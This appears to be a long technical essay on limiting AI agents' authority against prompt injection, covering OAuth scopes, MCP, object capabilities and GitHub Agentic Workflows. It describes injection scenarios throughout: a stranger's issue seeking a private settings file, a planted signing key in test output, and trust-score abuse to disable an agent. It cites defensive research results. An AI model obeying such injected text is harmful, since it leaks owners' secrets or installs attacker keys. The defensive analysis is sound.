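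Token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a program trade one token for another, usually a narrower one. OpenAI recommends this kind of exchange in its enterprise guide. Each job gets a task token tied to the running agent and the person who started the job, and the agent's software exchanges it for short-lived credentials that cover one resource and action. The authorization server narrows the permissions, whereas some capability tokens let the holder narrow them.

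A token from such an exchange can include an actor claim, which names the program acting for the person in `sub`. If the assistant hands work to a second agent, nested actor claims can list both. Under RFC 8693, services should consider only the current actor when deciding access and treat earlier ones as information. The list leaves out the stranger because it names parties that acted, and the stranger only wrote something that one of them read.

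Sender-constrained tokens (RFC 9449, known as DPoP) protect against token theft. An ordinary bearer token works for anyone who has a copy. With DPoP, the client must also sign a proof for each request with a private key, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. The proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. DPoP doesn't help when injected text misleads the agent, because the agent's own software holds the key and signs the harmful request like any other.

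Rich authorization requests (RFC 9396) make the biggest difference to what a grant can express. If the developer wants the assistant to post a comment on issue 42, an ordinary request might ask for this scope:

```
issues:write
```

A detailed request for the same task could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "issue_comment",
  "locations": ["https://api.code.example"],
  "actions": ["create"],
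  "identifier": "public-repo/issues/42"
}
```

The scope would let the assistant comment on any issue the developer can comment on. The detailed request covers one issue thread, and it records the service, the action and the issue together, which preserves a combination that separate lists would lose. Each service defines its own types, so a bank could add fields for the amount and the payee. But neither the scope nor the detailed request identifies who asked for the comment or limits its content.

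*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which to limit an agent to the access it needs: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the arguments are, how much data comes back, and what a helper agent receives. An ordinary OAuth scope works mainly at the first level, though a detailed request can also limit the arguments.

### OAuth in the Model Context Protocol

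Many agents use OAuth through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A program called an MCP server offers the tools, and the agent connects to it through an MCP client.

The current rules are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the version released on July 28, 2026. Authorization is optional and applies to servers that communicate over HTTP. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should take credentials from their environment instead. Where the rules apply, clients must use resource indicators, and a server must reject any token that the authorization server didn't issue for it. The server also must not pass the client's token on to another service.

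Other rules guard against impostors. Clients must check which authorization server sent a reply, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) change list bars them from reusing one authorization server's credentials at another. The protocol's security guidance describes a confused deputy attack, in which a malicious client obtains an authorization code through an intermediary server without the user's proper consent. These protections are useful, but they establish which program is making a request and don't check the text that prompted it.

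The MCP server largely determines which scopes the agent asks for. If a client makes a request without a token, the server should reply with the scopes that the request needs. If the reply doesn't list any, the client requests every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to contain only the minimum for basic use. When a later request needs more, the server returns an error naming the missing scopes, and the client asks for a new token with

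S_new = S_requested ∪ S_needed

where S_requested is the set it has already asked for. The union keeps the agent from losing permissions it needs for other work, but it also means that the set can only grow through this process. If the assistant starts with `issues:read` and the stranger's report leads it to try the private repository, the client will ask for `repo:read` as well. The owner then sees a request that looks reasonable for someone fixing faults, and the consent screen need not mention the stranger. (An agent that can click through the screen itself creates a further problem.)

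The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that it assumes a person will approve access in a browser. Their Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated on November 16, lists DPoP, agent identities and token exchange as planned work and schedules the next version for March 30, 2027.

### A draft standard for agents

In `draft-klrc-aiagent-auth`, Kasselman and colleagues, who work at companies including AWS, Okta and OpenAI, try to show how existing standards can cover agents in general. The third revision dates from July 2026. An IETF working group on the identity of running software has since adopted the draft and replaced it with `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. It is still a work in progress, not a standard.

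The draft gives every agent its own identifier and requires services to consider both the agent in `client_id` and the person in `sub`. It forbids giving the language model access to credentials, so that injected text can't get the model to reveal them. A click on "approve" in the agent's own interface doesn't count as authorisation. The authorization server has to issue a grant that reflects the approval, for example after sending a notification to the user's phone.

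The draft recommends using transaction tokens inside a service. A program can't reuse one of these tokens for another transaction or with a different amount, which would limit what an attacker could do with a token found in a log file.

The draft calls the agent's task a "mission", usually written in ordinary language. Someone is supposed to work out the permissions the mission needs before the agent requests them, but the draft doesn't cover how. Researchers have tried to automate this step.

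### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) choose from the scopes that services already offer. They object to hand-written policies because these require security expertise, and to using a language model to confine an agent because that gives no rigorous guarantee. MiniScope instead places each broader scope above the narrower ones it includes. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), MiniScope settles the remaining choices with an integer program, which finds the combination of yes-or-no choices that meets a set of requirements with the lowest total weight.

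The program needs a weight for each scope because containment often doesn't determine which of two scopes is smaller. Google Drive has one scope for reading all of a user's files and another for reading and changing only the files that the user has opened or created with the app. Either would let an agent read a single chosen file. The first covers more files and the second allows more actions, so neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima* points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether the lowest-weight solution is unique. If it isn't, the agent's access may depend on how someone weighed reading all files against changing a few.

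The smallest available scope may also be too large. *OAuthHub* (2026), which covers 62 apps from Google's marketplace, suggests that Google's scopes are often broader than an app needs. The app then has to download raw data and discard what it doesn't need. An agent with that access could put the unneeded data in its prompt.

### Authorising a task instead of a tool

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that making scopes finer can't solve the problem. A scope covers a kind of action, such as transferring money, while a user asks for a particular action, such as transferring $100 to Bob. A bank can't define a scope for every amount and recipient. A rich authorization request can name both, but then each call needs its own grant, and people who are repeatedly asked for approval tend to turn on automatic approval. Some of the values a request would need also don't exist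 yet when the user consents.

Their system, PAuth, treats the user's request as the authorisation. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from an account at Chase. A language model working for Chase translates the request into a rule for the call that Chase should expect:

```
transfer(user, Citi, Citi.getBalance(user) / 4)
```

The agent requests the balance from Citi, and Citi returns $400 in a signed envelope that records how Citi produced the figure. Ordinary code at Chase can verify the envelope and accept a $100 payment to Citi. A payment of $101, or of $100 to anyone else, would need the user's explicit approval. AuthGraph checks values in a similar way, but PAuth's check runs at the services, so it can work even if malware controls the agent.

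Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 ordinary tasks, 44 of which needed at least three tool calls. It allowed all 100 without further approval and blocked all 634 calls in which the researchers had changed a value, substituted a tool or skipped a condition. Ordinary scopes would have allowed every call in which only a value had been changed. This is a strong result for tasks whose steps follow from the request, though the 634 calls came from a fixed set, not from attackers who adapted to the system.

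PAuth also relies on several assumptions:

- the request is unambiguous
- the user reviews it carefully before submitting it
- the interface shows the user exactly what the services will receive
- each service's language model translates it correctly
- each service is truthful about its own data

Four language models made no translation errors on the AgentDojo cases, and most errors on harder tasks would probably cause extra approval requests rather than harmful actions. The assumptions about the request are harder to satisfy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended. PAuth also requires services to see the task, and OAuth services normally don't see it.

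### Are finer grants enough?

An operator could reasonably decide that it doesn't matter who wrote an instruction if the agent's permissions are narrow enough. An agent whose token only allows it to read one report can't delete that report, whoever asks. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested this with five small open models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. After a model had read injected text and chosen an action, the software replayed the same request with different kinds of token. This isolates the effect of the token, because a model might choose a different action on each run.

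With a broad token, harmful actions took effect in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases, depending on the model. When the token was limited to the task's actions and resources, no harmful actions took effect, and the service didn't refuse any permitted request that a model made after reading the injected text. Adding DPoP didn't change the number of harmful actions.

The experiment was almost certain to find zero harmful actions getting through, because Hagverdiyev counted an action as harmful only if it was outside the task's permitted list, and the service refused everything outside that list. The researchers also wrote the lists. The experiment is still useful because it shows how often these models chose actions that a narrow token would stop, but it doesn't show what happens when a harmful action is on the list.

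OpenAI's guide gives an example of that case. An invoice agent detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor and amount are within the agent's limits, but renewing commits the company to a contract, and nobody asked the agent to do that. A grant that named only the vendor and a maximum amount would allow the payment.

Zhu and Wang (2026) argue in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* that a valid credential doesn't show whether a request came from the user or from an injected document. An organisation may have good reasons to give an agent both a reading scope and an export scope. If a user asks for a summary of an attachment that contains an instruction to export all records, any resulting export request will carry a valid token with the right scope.

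They propose a trusted gateway that issues a short-lived certificate for each request, based only on the user's authenticated message and not on attachments, web pages or tool results. The certificate can narrow the agent's standing permissions but never widen them. For the summary, the certificate would permit only reading and summarizing, so the gateway would hide the export tool or refuse calls to it. A request to find duplicate records and delete the one the user picks would need two certificates, with the second issued only after the user has chosen a record.

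In 306 trials with live models, no unsafe action took effect. The gateway accepted more authority than it should have, at rates between 9% and 27%, but only for drafts that it never executed. Removing this excess was possible but substantially reduced usefulness. The paper concludes that the main remaining difficulty is writing a precise certificate.

The two views are closer than they seem, because a certificate is also a finer grant. A sufficiently exact grant makes the attacker's text irrelevant only when the permissions follow from the user's words alone, as they do for "pay a quarter of my balance". For "deal with the open issues", the right action depends on what strangers have written. A grant broad enough to fix a fault in the private repository and reply in public would also allow the leak of the settings file.

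### Who could sign the user's request?

A service could require a signed copy of the user's request with every call, and rich authorization requests would let it define a field for one. But someone would have to vouch for the copy. The tags that Fei and colleagues attach to user messages come from the harness, so they help a check that relies on the harness but are weak evidence for a bank that doesn't trust it.

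The authorization server is a better candidate for the owner's requests because it already verifies who the owner is. It could display each request on a separate device and sign it once the owner approves. The owner would then have to approve every task, though not every call. For the teammate's requests, the messaging service could sign a statement that the teammate's account sent the message, but the code-hosting site would also have to match that account to one of its own users. The site could confirm the source of the stranger's report itself, since it records which account posted it.

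These signatures would establish who wrote each text, but not which texts influenced a particular call. Only the harness, or a company that runs the model and receives the full prompt, can report what the model had read. A compromised harness could send the owner's signed request and leave out the stranger's report, and the service couldn't tell. PAuth doesn't need a complete list of influences because it checks whether the call follows from the request, but this again works only if the request determines the call.

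The MCP maintainers are also discussing proof that a human is present. This would help services distinguish interactive programs from unattended agents, but it wouldn't establish what the person had asked for. Even a genuine signature on the full request can't show that the signer understood it. The employee in Anthropic's exercise, who ran an attacker's prompt in good faith, would probably have signed the request too.

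## Do object capabilities keep the three questions apart or join them?

With OAuth, the harness supplies the token and the model supplies the name of the resource, which it may have taken from a stranger's text. An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it, so a name alone gives no access. Capabilities therefore join the limits on where an agent may act and what it may touch more tightly than scopes do, but they do much less to control whose words lead the agent to use a reference.

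### How a compiler overwrote the bills

Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers:

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. The staff wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so they made the compiler record them in a file called `(SYSX)STAT`. To allow this, they gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in its own directory.
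3. The same directory contained the billing records, in `(SYSX)BILL`.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file. The system found that the compiler had a licence to write there and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The obvious repairs don't work. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to anything in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to files there. Checking only for `(SYSX)BILL` would leave the directory's other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until Tymshare added the licence.

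According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify to the operating system which one to use. It was supposed to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the user's authority. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. At one point the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

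### Passing the file instead of its name

With capabilities, the compiler holds a reference to the statistics file from the start. The user passes it a second reference, to the file that should receive the debugging output. The compiler writes statistics through the first reference and debugging output through the second. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file has no reference to it to pass, and typing the file's name has no effect because the compiler doesn't accept names.

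*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for "authority that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". It compares this to a door that opens by itself, without a key, for anyone allowed through. Unix file access works this way, since a program names a file and the request either succeeds or fails. Most agents' file tools work the same way, since the model supplies a path and the harness opens the file with whatever rights the harness has.

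Ordinary operating systems also support the other style. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, compare two Unix commands that copy a file:

```
cp foo.txt bar.txt
cat < foo.txt > bar.txt
```

The `cp` program receives two file names, so it needs the right to open any file the user might name. When the user instead runs `cat` with redirected input and output, the shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`. `cat` needs no other access to files, but Unix still gives it all of the user's authority.

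A harness could copy the second style by opening the files its owner has chosen and showing the model only a number for each. A stranger's text could then never add a file to the set. But an owner who types "deal with the open issues" hasn't chosen any files, because finding the right ones is part of the job. This is probably why agent systems still let the model name things.

### How references spread

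Miller and Shapiro trace the model back to a 1966 design by Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, in which each computation had a list of capabilities. In the later object-capability model, a program component starts with the references its creator gave it. It gets others only by creating new objects or receiving references in messages. Alice can introduce Bob to Carol only if she already holds references to both. Miller and Shapiro summarise the rule as "only connectivity begets connectivity". If no chain of references links two groups of programs, nothing inside either group can create one.

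A holder can also pass on less access than it has, which is called attenuation. To let Bob read a file but not change it, Alice can create an object that holds the full reference but answers only read requests, and give Bob a reference to that object. A similar intermediary object lets her withdraw the access later.

The idea grew into a general approach to building software. *Robust Composition*, Agent Communications Vault's online summary of Mark Miller's 2006 doctoral thesis of the same name, describes the thesis as the founding synthesis of the object-capability tradition. Miller treated access control as part of the larger problem of getting separately written programs to cooperate without interfering destructively with one another.

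### What a capability joins

A capability for commenting on issue 42 specifies both the operation and its target. A rich authorization request can do this too, but an ordinary scope can't. Capabilities can therefore represent Ana and Ben's permissions from the earlier example, which neither separate lists nor tables of pairs could. Ana's session holds one reference for tool X on file 1 and another for tool Y on file 2, while Ben's holds one for X on file 2 and another for Y on file 1. These four references represent the policy exactly, using two sessions instead of four agents. Capability systems normally give each session its own rights. Miller and colleagues point out that systems based on access lists usually assign rights to user accounts instead, because a list is hard to maintain when its subjects are often created and removed.

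The principal is only implicit in this arrangement. The references in Ana's session don't name her, and the policy holds because someone gave the right references to the right session. Similarly, the compiler can tell its two references apart because one came with the program and the other from the user. How a reference arrived shows who granted a permission, but not whose text led to its use. If Ana opens a file that contains a stranger's instruction to approve an invoice, her session can approve the invoice with a valid reference.

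Each capability also joins the three questions only for itself, and doesn't limit how its holder combines it with others. An assistant that holds one reference for reading the settings file and another for commenting on issue 42 can read the file and post its contents there without exceeding either capability.

### Can capabilities stop secrets from leaking?

In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a capability system without additional checks could not stop this kind of leak. Miller and colleagues describe the argument in detail. It concerns two military rules, that a program may read data only at or below its own clearance and may write data only at or above it. Alice has low clearance and Bob has high clearance, and each level has its own storage area. The attack takes three steps:

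1. Alice, who may write to the low area, stores her capability for doing so in that area.
2. Bob, who may read the low area, reads the capability and now holds it too.
3. Bob reads a secret from the high area and writes it to the low area, where Alice can read it.

Miller and colleagues reply that the attack assumes programs can put a capability anywhere they can put data. Nearly all capability systems treat the two differently, so the right to read data from an area can be separate from the right to read capabilities from it. If Bob gets only the right to read data from the low area, the second step fails because he can read Alice's data but cannot pick up her capability. They also cite a formal verification from 2000 showing that systems with these separate controls can enforce both rules.

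The reply to Boebert is convincing for operating systems that keep capabilities separate from data, but it concedes that he was right about systems where a capability is just a string of bits with no extra protection. The signed tokens that many agents use are also strings of bits, which is another reason to keep them out of the prompt or tie each one to its holder, as DPoP does.

### Macaroons and records of responsibility

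Macaroons, which Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, are tokens that a holder can narrow without contacting the service that issued them. They rely on HMAC, a function that computes a tag from a secret key and a piece of text. Nobody can feasibly compute the tag without the key. The service has a secret key k and starts the token with

t₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)

Each restriction, called a caveat, then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

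tᵢ = HMAC(tᵢ₋₁, caveatᵢ)

The token contains the identifier, the caveats and only the latest tag. Any holder can use that tag to add another caveat. Removing a caveat would require an earlier tag, which the token no longer contains. The service knows k, so it can recompute the whole chain and check that every caveat is satisfied.

Suppose the assistant has a macaroon for the public repository. Before giving it to a helper, the assistant's software could add the caveats "comments only", "issue 42 only" and "for the next ten minutes". A caveat can also require proof from another service, for example that a particular person is logged in. But as with an OAuth token, the repository's service can't tell whose text led the helper to comment.

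In a capability system, a request can also arrive with a valid reference but no record of who is responsible for it. Horton, a protocol that Miller, Jed Donnelley and Alan Karp published in 2007, adds such a record. When Alice gives Bob access to Carol, Horton puts intermediary objects between them. Carol can then attribute Bob's requests to Bob and stop accepting them if he misbehaves. For an agent, the record would show which helper used a permission and who had passed it on. It would still omit the stranger who wrote the fault report, because the stranger never held a reference.

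### A model still chooses among its references

Capabilities fixed the compiler partly because a programmer had decided, once, which reference to use for each output. Miller and colleagues say that removing ambient authority makes confused deputies avoidable but doesn't rule them out. A program still has to keep track of what each permission is for, and one that tries all its permissions until one works can still be a confused deputy. A language model chooses which reference to use at each step, and its prompt may contain a stranger's text at the time. The stranger can't add a reference but can influence which of the available ones the model uses.

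An agent should hold as few references as possible at any moment, and three systems pursue this in different ways. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which gives each agent in a coding team its own permissions. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed token for each tool call. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that limits what an agent can pass on when it gives work to another.

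| System | What a capability binds | Who issues it | What can shrink when an agent delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CapScope | a kind of action (read, write or run) and a range of paths or commands | ordinary code, from a model's proposal | the range |
| AgentCap | agent, session, action, resource, declared purpose, time limit and number of calls | a policy engine, under rules the developer wrote | time, number of calls and further delegation |
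| DelegateGuard | agent, purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and delegation depth | a trusted program, from a template for the task | every part except the agent, which changes |

Bouras and colleagues state that CapScope is not an object-capability system. The model still names a file by its path, and the software looks for any permission in the agent's store that covers the request. By the 2003 definition this is still ambient authority, because the model doesn't select the permission it uses. There is much less of it, though. AgentCap and DelegateGuard also check the model's requests from outside. Hardy warned that systems which added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. That doesn't seem to have happened here, but the guarantee is weaker than in a pure capability system, because it depends entirely on the software that matches names to permissions.

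DelegateGuard's grants also have the weakness of separate lists. Each grant contains a set of labels, a set of operations and a set of destinations, and allows every combination of them. If one grant covers private and public data and both the private chat and the public thread, it lets private data go to the public thread. To prevent this, the owner would need a separate grant for each permitted pairing.

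### Where the three systems put provenance

CapScope considers provenance once, at the start. A model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents, and predicts which permissions the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as a fixed upper limit before any agent reads a file that an attacker could have written. Text that the agents read later can influence how they use their permissions, but it can't raise the limit.

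AgentCap checks provenance whenever it issues a token. A developer marks arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment, and AgentCap rejects a value for them that comes only from untrusted text. If the recipient's name also appears in the user's request, the payment can go ahead. AgentCap therefore checks the source of an argument, the action and the resource together, much as IntentCap does. The declared purpose adds less, because the model supplies it and injected text could lead the model to declare a false one.

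DelegateGuard records which channel, such as a tool's output or another agent's message, influenced an action. This record is only for later audit, and the permission check doesn't use it. An investigator could learn from it that the stranger's text was involved, which is more than an ordinary access log would show.

### What per-agent permissions stopped

CapScope's results are the most useful for judging whether splitting permissions among agents helps. In one example, a developer asks a team of agents to fix failing tests. One agent runs the tests, and another edits the code. In a message planted in the test output, an attacker claims that a signing key has changed and gives a new key to put in an ordinary source file. The attacker knows the new key, so installing it would let the attacker forge login tokens.

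A single policy for the whole task has to allow changes to source files, because the repair needs them. It would therefore let the test runner install the attacker's key. CapScope gives the test runner no right to write, so the software refuses the change.

Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, running each arrangement 75 times. Every run used the same model and the same team of four agents, so the arrangements differed mainly in their permissions.

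| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
| One policy for the task | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

Successful attacks fell from 33 to 3, and the number of repairs didn't fall. Most of the extra time probably came from the model's reaction to refusals. In 27 of the 34 runs where it proposed the attacker's action, it did so more than once. All three successful attacks came through an instruction file that the coordinating agent loads automatically. Injected text can lead a coordinator to delegate a permission the attacker wants, if the task's limit allows that permission.

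CapScope is also not meant to protect secrets. An agent can use search commands to look at files outside its read scope, and it can still move data by following a permitted read with a permitted write.

### Can a policy engine stop the rest?

AgentCap did well on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another benchmark of injection attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in ordinary tasks completed |
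|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap completed 78.35% of ordinary tasks and Progent completed 68.04%. The comparison somewhat favours AgentCap, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies in advance from the benchmark's tools and user tasks, whereas a model wrote Progent's during each run. A company that runs the same few tasks every day could write such policies in advance, but the owner of a personal assistant mostly couldn't.

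The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o show how much depends on those policies. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used arguments that the policy didn't mark as sensitive, or came through fields it didn't label as untrusted.

AgentCap also has a trust score that could be turned against its users. Each refused request multiplies an agent's score by 0.7. It starts at 0.8, so after three refusals in a row it is

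0.8 × 0.7³ ≈ 0.274

This is below the default threshold of 0.3, so the software revokes all the agent's permissions. A stranger whose text provokes three forbidden requests could therefore disable the assistant, even without getting anything else.

### The destination that has to stay open

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows with agents that exchanged messages and could retry after a refusal. Without restrictions, secrets leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs. With DelegateGuard, they leaked in nine, and the agents completed all 45 ordinary tasks. All nine leaks were in the code-review workflow, where the agent was supposed to post a public comment.

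Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no check of this kind can avoid such leaks. If it allows a harmless comment without examining the content, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret when the agent, purpose, operation, labels and destination are the same. The proof takes the labels as given. If the software reliably labelled the private settings, and the grant for the public thread left out that label, DelegateGuard would refuse to post them. The result matters most when the public destination legitimately receives data with the same label, or when an agent can drop the label. In the tests of deliberate evasion, the untrusted agent declared its own labels.

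A detector that examined the content stopped every leak in those tests, but it also blocked four of the five legitimate messages. DelegateGuard blocked none of the five and let three of 26 attacks leak data, the same number as a simple list of allowed destinations. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after someone had cancelled its task or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard refused all ten, while the list permitted them.

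The initial grant matters more than the checks that follow. Adding one unnecessary outside address to the grant let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed, although the checking code hadn't changed.

### One request, three agents

Suppose the developer in the running example writes in the private chat, "Fix the fault in issue 42 and reply to the person who reported it." The stranger's report describes a real fault and also asks for the private settings file. The assistant divides the work among a coordinator, a fixer and a replier. The fault is in `src/parser.py`, and the settings file is in a separate folder, `config/`.

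| Holder | May read | May change | May post to |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task as a whole | issue 42, both repositories | the private repository | issue 42 |
| Coordinator | issue 42 | nothing | nothing |
| Fixer | `src/` in the private repository | `src/parser.py` | nothing |
| Replier | issue 42, the public repository | nothing | issue 42 |

Every agent has a subset of the task's rights. As in CapScope, the coordinator can delegate permissions that it can't use itself. None of the three agents can open the settings file, so the stranger's request for it fails even if the stranger misleads all of them.

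But the subset rule doesn't guarantee this division. The task's limit covers the whole private repository, so a misled coordinator could give the replier access to `config/` without breaking the rule. The owner could leave `config/` out of the limit from the start. Ordinary code could also stop any agent from holding permission both to read private data and to post publicly, and AgentCap's policies can include rules against dangerous combinations.

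Private material can still reach the thread through messages. Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, what a program may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can cause through others. If Alice may read a file and sends Bob its text, Bob has the authority to read it without the permission. Similarly, the fixer could quote private code in its report to the coordinator, the coordinator could pass the quotation to the replier, and the replier could post it. To prevent this, the software could limit the fixer's report to "fixed" or "not fixed", or attach a secrecy label that follows the text.

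The fixer's right to change `src/parser.py` comes from the owner, so the stranger's influence doesn't cancel it. The assistant can therefore repair the fault, whereas the cautious rule in *Conflux* would have prevented the repair. But if the stranger's description leads the fixer to add a security hole to that file, every permission in the chain will still be valid, and the owner will have to find the hole by reviewing the change.

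## What happened when GitHub put all three limits into one product?

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source tool that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for automated jobs. A developer can divide work among agents, as with the coordinator, fixer and replier, and set separate limits for each. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that GitHub opened the tool to every repository on its site on October 28, 2026.

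The owner writes each workflow as a text file, with settings at the top and the task in ordinary English underneath. The settings cover whose text the agent may read, what it may write and which repositories it may open, so they closely match the three limits. But in July 2026, researchers showed that an agent in such a workflow could publish the contents of a private repository.

### One workflow, setting by setting

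Suppose the developer in the running example wants an agent to answer fault reports in the public repository. The settings might look like this:

```yaml
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened, labeled]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
network:
  allowed: [defaults]
tools:
  github:
    allowed-repos: ["dev/public-app"]
    min-integrity: approved
    approval-labels: ["agent-approved"]
safe-outputs:
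  add-comment:
    max: 1
```

The `min-integrity` and `approval-labels` settings limit provenance. `safe-outputs` and `network` limit the venue, while `allowed-repos` and `permissions` limit resource scope.

GitHub's reference page for the provenance filter defines four minimum levels of trust. Each level admits everything above it in the table as well.

| Minimum level | What it adds to the agent's view |
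|---|---|
| `merged` | merged pull requests (accepted proposals to change the code) and commits on the main branch |
| `approved` | posts by the project's owners, members and collaborators, posts by trusted bots, and everything in private repositories |
| `unapproved` | posts by outside contributors, including first-time contributors |
| `none` | posts by people with no history in the project |

A gateway, a program between the agent and GitHub, checks each item that a tool call returns and removes those below the minimum level before the model sees them. An item's level depends on who posted it and whether the project has accepted it, so an attacker can't raise a message's level by rewording it. But if a maintainer (someone who manages the project) pastes a stranger's text into a comment, the text gets the maintainer's level. GitHub also acknowledges that posts from a maintainer's hijacked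 account would count as approved.

The levels also apply to what agents store between runs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) gives each level its own memory branch, which holds only data from runs at that level. This should prevent a run that trusts only merged code from reading notes left by a run that read strangers' issues.

To limit where the agent may act, the design gives it a read-only token. To post a comment, the agent records a request in a file, and a separate job with write permission checks the request and posts the comment. That job refuses any kind of action the settings don't declare and enforces the maximum number of each kind. By default, the job comments only on the issue that started the workflow, and the agent can choose a different one only if the owner sets the target to `"*"`.

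GitHub's *Under the hood* adds that ordinary code filters secrets and unwanted links out of the text. A firewall limits the agent's other connections to listed domains. The credentials for GitHub's tools and the model provider stay in separate containers from the agent. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the read-only defaults and separate write jobs don't protect a workflow if its author grants direct write permissions or adds custom jobs.

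The resource limit, `allowed-repos`, defaults to every repository the workflow's token can reach. According to GitHub's guide to its reading tools, that normally means the current repository and all public ones, because other private repositories need extra authentication. This default is safe enough until someone adds a broader token, perhaps to let the agent read one private library. The agent can then read every private repository the token covers, even though nobody has edited `allowed-repos`.

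### How a stranger's report reaches the agent

Suppose someone with no history in the project opens an issue that reports a real bug and also asks for the private settings file.

1. The new issue starts the workflow, and the agent requests the issue's text through the gateway.
2. The gateway assigns the issue the level `none` because of its author. The minimum is `approved`, so the gateway removes the text and logs the removal.
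3. The developer reads the report, decides that the fault is real and adds the label `agent-approved`, which starts the workflow again.
4. The issue now counts as approved, and the agent reads all of it, including the request for the settings file.
5. The agent can't open the private repository, because `allowed-repos` leaves it out and the token doesn't cover it.
6. The agent requests a comment about the fault, and the separate job posts it on the same issue.

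The developer's label covers the whole text, like an endorsement in Prudentia. It also stays on the issue if the stranger later edits the text, so the agent may read different words from the ones the developer approved. The limit on repositories keeps the settings file safe after step 4.

More than one rule can apply to an item. GitHub's reference page has the gateway use the first that matches:

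1. If the owner has blocked the author, the agent never sees the item.
2. If the item has a refusal label, its level is `none`.
3. If the author is on the owner's list of trusted users, its level is at least `approved`.
4. If the item has an approval label, its level is at least `approved`.
5. Otherwise, its level depends on the author's role, whether the project has merged it and whether the repository is private.

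If one maintainer approves an issue and another refuses it, the refusal overrides the approval. A refusal label is weaker than a block, though, because a workflow whose minimum is `none` will still read the item. Owners can also let maintainers raise or lower an item's level with emoji reactions, and disapproval takes precedence there too.

Under the rule for approval labels, an item counts as approved if it has the label, no matter who added it. An agent that sorts issues should therefore not be able to add that label, because text in a stranger's issue could lead the agent to approve that issue.

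Setup steps that run before the agent get a simpler filter. It applies the minimum level and the list of repositories but ignores the settings for blocked users, trusted users and labels. A blocked user's comment could therefore reach the agent if the comment's base level meets the minimum and a setup step saves it to a file that the agent later opens.

### Safe defaults and useful triage

Public repositories get the `approved` minimum automatically. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) dates this default to version 0.60.0, released on March 17. Private repositories get no filter, presumably because outsiders usually can't post in them.

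The default protects the agent from strangers by hiding their reports, so it doesn't suit a workflow meant to answer those reports. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to maintaining open-source projects, therefore lowers the minimum to `unapproved` for Repo Assist, a workflow that sorts incoming issues. The guide describes Repo Assist as seeing all incoming content, including from untrusted users. But according to its table, `unapproved` still hides issues from people with no prior relationship to the project, who probably write many of the first reports a popular project receives.

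The owner would have to choose `none` to see those reports. The guide recommends that level for spam detection and analytics that make no direct changes to GitHub. For Repo Assist, the guide relies on the declared outputs. An agent that may only label and comment can't open a pull request, even if a stranger's issue leads it to try, but it can still include private text in a public comment.

### How authority passed through GitLost

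*GitLost* (Levi, July 6, 2026) describes how researchers at Noma Security used such a comment. GitLost is the name of the vulnerability they reported. Their test had a public repository, `poc`, and a private one, `testlocal`, in the same organisation.

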